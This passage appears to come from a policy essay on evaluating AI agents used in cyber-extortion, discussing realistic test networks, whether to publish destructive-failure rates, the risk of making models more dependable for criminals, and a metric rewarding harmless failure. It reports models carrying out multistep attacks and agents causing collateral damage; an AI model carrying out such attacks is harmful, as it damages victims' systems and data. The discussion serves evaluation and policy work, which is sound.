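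A realistic test network is expensive because it needs plausible data, backups of varying quality, outsiders' machines and shared systems that a careless agent can break. The ANI-Gamut pilot lacked shared systems, and isolation between customers would have contained many mistakes. Defenders also matter, since they might stop an agent or provoke it into something rash. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) notes that models have carried out multistep attacks on their own in test networks without active defences, but judges that they can't yet complete a whole attack alone against a well-defended target. OpenAI's description of Astra suggests that this gap is closing. A destructive-failure rate from an undefended test network may be a poor guide to the rate against targets with or without strong defences.

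Publishing the results could help attackers, just as write-ups of ransomware bugs can. An extortionist who read that a model's agents lose the decryption key in one run out of five would know what to check. Within weeks of the first attack, JADEPUFFER's operator had a tool that kept its keys, though nobody outside the operation knows whether Sysdig's article prompted the change.

Wang and colleagues released all their attack templates, arguing that the attacks required no special ability and followed published patterns. That argument is weaker for a list of the mistakes that ruin extortion attempts, because an unskilled criminal doesn't know about those mistakes. Evaluators could publish the overall rate of destructive failure and share the details only with developers, governments and companies that help victims.

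The most serious drawback is the incentive to make models more dependable for criminals. Training a model to back up data before deleting it and to test every key would help honest users and extortionists alike. When the SABench team told three models to stop and ask before certain risky changes, collateral damage fell by 52–71%, but the share of tasks completed also fell by 13–17 percentage points. A criminal, like an honest user, might accept fewer completed tasks in exchange for less collateral damage.

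Giving developers credit only for raising the share of attempts that fail harmlessly, 1 − p − q, could weaken the incentive. In the ten-run example that share is 40% for both models, so a developer who turned B into A would gain nothing. Refusing more requests or stopping the agent before it touched the database would raise that share. This measure ignores severity, so a regulator would still need separate figures for success and destructive failure. A model that is useless for everything also fails harmlessly, so the developer would have to show that honest users could still get their work done.
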